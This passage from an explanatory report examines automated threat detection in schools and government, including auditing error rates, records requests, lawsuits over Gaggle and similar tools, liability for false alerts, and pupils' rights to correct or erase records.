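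Journalists have partly audited speech detectors. Kao and Gillum recorded pupils' screams and counted how many an aggression detector missed, but they had no data from schools that used it. The Dallas Morning News read thousands of real Social Sentinel alerts but couldn't check unflagged posts for threats the service had missed. A police force whose contract allowed it could give an auditor both the alerts and a sample of what the system didn't flag.

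### What public records reveal

Federal AI inventories list systems and their purposes but rarely help the public judge their accuracy. ICE's entry for its tip-sorting tool, for instance, gives no error rates. Privacy assessments describe what data an agency collects and who can see it, but they can be out of date or incomplete, as with the FBI's tip database. A contract can reveal more. A reader of New York's could have worked out that the company would lose nothing by sending a false alert.

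Records requests can produce the alerts themselves, as they did in Boston, but agencies may take years to answer and may withhold a great deal. US Citizenship and Immigration Services released its *Review of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency 2.0 Social Media Pilot* (2016) with passages removed under the Freedom of Information Act exemptions for officials' internal deliberations and law enforcement techniques.

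Police argue that people who know the search terms or the threshold can word their messages to avoid detection. That is a good reason to keep a list of gang slang secret but a weak reason to hide error rates, because a person planning an attack gains very little from learning that 13% of alerts were correct. Suppliers want to protect their code and training data, and an agency can respect that while publishing the results of its own tests. Schools have to protect pupils' privacy, so they may need to combine categories with only a few alerts in published figures.

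### Lawsuits against schools

Nine current and former students sued the Lawrence school district in August 2025. They allege that Gaggle's searches of their files violated their constitutional rights to free speech and to freedom from unreasonable searches. The district then asked the court to dismiss the case, partly because it had stopped using Gaggle. Smith reports in *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit* that the district didn't mention it was now monitoring students with a similar product, ManagedMethods.

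In October 2025, students requested records about the switch and about what would happen to Gaggle's data. The district said the requests could involve 10,000 documents and cost almost $13,000 to process. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge finds Lawrence school district violated open records law*, Judge Kathryn Vratil ruled in April 2026 that the district had broken the law by failing to respond properly. She later found that it hadn't acted in good faith and ordered it to pay more than $113,000 towards the students' legal costs.

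That award concerned only the records. The dispute over monitoring is due to go before a jury in January 2027, according to *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026). Vratil has already dismissed the graduates' requests for an order against future monitoring, because the district no longer monitors them. She also removed the school board and two school administrators from the case, leaving the district as the only defendant. The defence has argued that the students can't sue for damages in federal court, the Lawrence Journal-World reported. If the judge agrees, the graduates could win their case but receive very little.

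The family of the 13-year-old whom police arrested in Tennessee over a joke in a school chat sued the Williamson County school board in June 2024, according to the Elizabethton Star's *'You can blame Gov. Bill Lee'*. The board argued that state law required it to suspend her and call the police whether or not the threat was serious. Judge Aleta Trauger said this reading "leads to absurdity" and asked whether the law would also cover a pupil who threatened to shoot people from the moon with a space laser. In November 2024 she allowed the case to proceed because she found it plausible that the board had suspended the girl without due process. The case was still pending in January 2025, ProPublica reported.

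*Public Schools' Eye of Sauron* (Dunn, 2026) describes an Arizona pupil who was drafting an email to his teacher about a bad grade, at his mother's suggestion. He typed several jokes on his school laptop and deleted them without sending them, including one about shooting up the school that he read aloud to his mother. The principal phoned her within an hour. She explained the joke, but the school still suspended him. The family's appeals to the school authorities failed, and in September 2026 their lawsuit was before a state trial court.

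Dunn thinks the pupil has a strong case because the US Supreme Court limited schools' power over off-campus speech in *Mahanoy v. B. L.* (2021). But the justices also wrote that schools may have an interest in regulating threats against teachers or pupils, so the case may depend on whether words that the pupil deleted and showed only to his mother can be a threat.

Some people have won settlements after reports or arrests that didn't involve detection software. A school in Chattanooga paid $100,000 in 2025 over its response to a pupil's spoken remark and agreed to report only "valid" threats, according to ProPublica. Techdirt's *Tennessee stories* describes an $835,000 settlement for a former police officer arrested over an online post. Such settlements give schools and police a financial reason to check a message before acting on it, whether a person or software flagged it.

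### Challenges to federal monitoring

To sue over federal monitoring of posts, a plaintiff normally also has to show that the monitoring harmed them personally. People can rarely do this when an agency reads their posts in secret, because they can't prove it happened. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the army's surveillance of lawful political activity. The plaintiffs had argued that the mere existence of the surveillance discouraged people from speaking. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the court ruled that a group including lawyers and journalists could not sue because they hadn't shown that the government was about to intercept their own communications.

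The labour unions that sued the government in October 2025 may have an easier case if their members can point to things they stopped posting or action officials took against them. An audit can also supply evidence. The 2017 DHS OIG report is an exhibit in *Doc Society*, a lawsuit over a rule requiring visa applicants to disclose their social media accounts.

### Who is responsible for a wrong decision

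In the Tennessee case, Gaggle's chief executive told the Associated Press that the school system had not used the product as intended. The school board blamed state law. Officers could point to the report they had received from the school. Each organisation made only part of the decision and could shift the blame elsewhere.

American law makes it hard to hold suppliers, officials and school districts to account. People can sue public bodies and officials who violate their constitutional rights, but a private supplier is usually liable under those rules only if it acted on the state's behalf. Officials have "qualified immunity" from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. A school district is generally liable for its own policies, but not for one employee's mistake. A pupil who was wronged may therefore be unable to recover damages from any of them.

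WPLN News describes a 12-year-old in Nashville who reposted a screenshot of other people threatening to attack schools. He said the screenshot came from a Spanish-language news site. The FBI flagged the post to the school and the police, officers held him overnight, and the school expelled him. The FBI had reason to pass on an alarming post quickly, but the school had more time, and Tennessee law required it to assess whether he had made a valid threat. Experts said the school hadn't done this properly.

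Four teenagers sued in November 2026 over the camera system that mistook a bag of Doritos for a gun in Baltimore County, according to 1059 The Rock's *High School Students Sue Over AI System That Flagged Doritos Bag* (2026). Security staff had cancelled the alert before the principal contacted the school's police officer. A fair division of responsibility would depend on what each party could have checked at the time. The supplier could have tested the system's error rate, the school could have made sure everyone knew the alert had been cancelled, and the police could have asked who had verified the alert.

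A contract can require the supplier to compensate the buyer when a system performs poorly. New York City's contract for its gunshot detection system gave the police a credit worth two weeks' fees for a borough if the system missed its performance target there in at least two months of a quarter. A school could demand a similar credit when too many alerts turn out to be false, but it would also need one for missed threats. Otherwise, the supplier could avoid giving the credit by sending fewer alerts.

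### Whether people learn of a flag and can have it erased

Pupils usually learn of a flag when the school punishes them or phones their parents. A chatbot user may find out only when the police arrive. If a reviewer closes the alert without acting, the person who wrote the message will probably never learn of it, even if a copy stays on file.

In American schools, the federal privacy law FERPA lets parents inspect their child's education records and ask the school to correct inaccurate or misleading ones. These rights pass to the pupil at 18. If the school refuses a correction, the family can request a hearing, and if they lose they can add a statement to the file. An alert that a district keeps, or that a supplier keeps on its behalf, probably counts as an education record, but the law excludes records that a school's own police unit creates for law enforcement. California also requires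 schools to destroy information they gather from social media within a year of the pupil leaving or turning 18.

The federal Privacy Act gives US citizens and permanent residents a right to see and correct records that agencies hold on them, but agencies can exempt law enforcement files, and the FBI has exempted many of its own. British and EU law gives people a right to ask the police to erase unlawfully held data. Police can refuse to confirm what they hold if doing so would harm an investigation.

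Even a successful request to correct or delete a record may affect only one copy. The supplier may still have a screenshot, the school may have a disciplinary note, and the police may have a log entry that they have shared with another agency. A court that dismisses a charge doesn't automatically delete any of these. The operator should record who receives each alert so that it can send them a correction if the alert proves wrong.

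Erasing records of false alarms conflicts with the auditor's need to count them. An operator can reduce this conflict by removing the person's name and account details while keeping the message, the score and the outcome. The wording of a message can still identify its writer, so the operator should also restrict access to the text and delete it once the auditors have finished.
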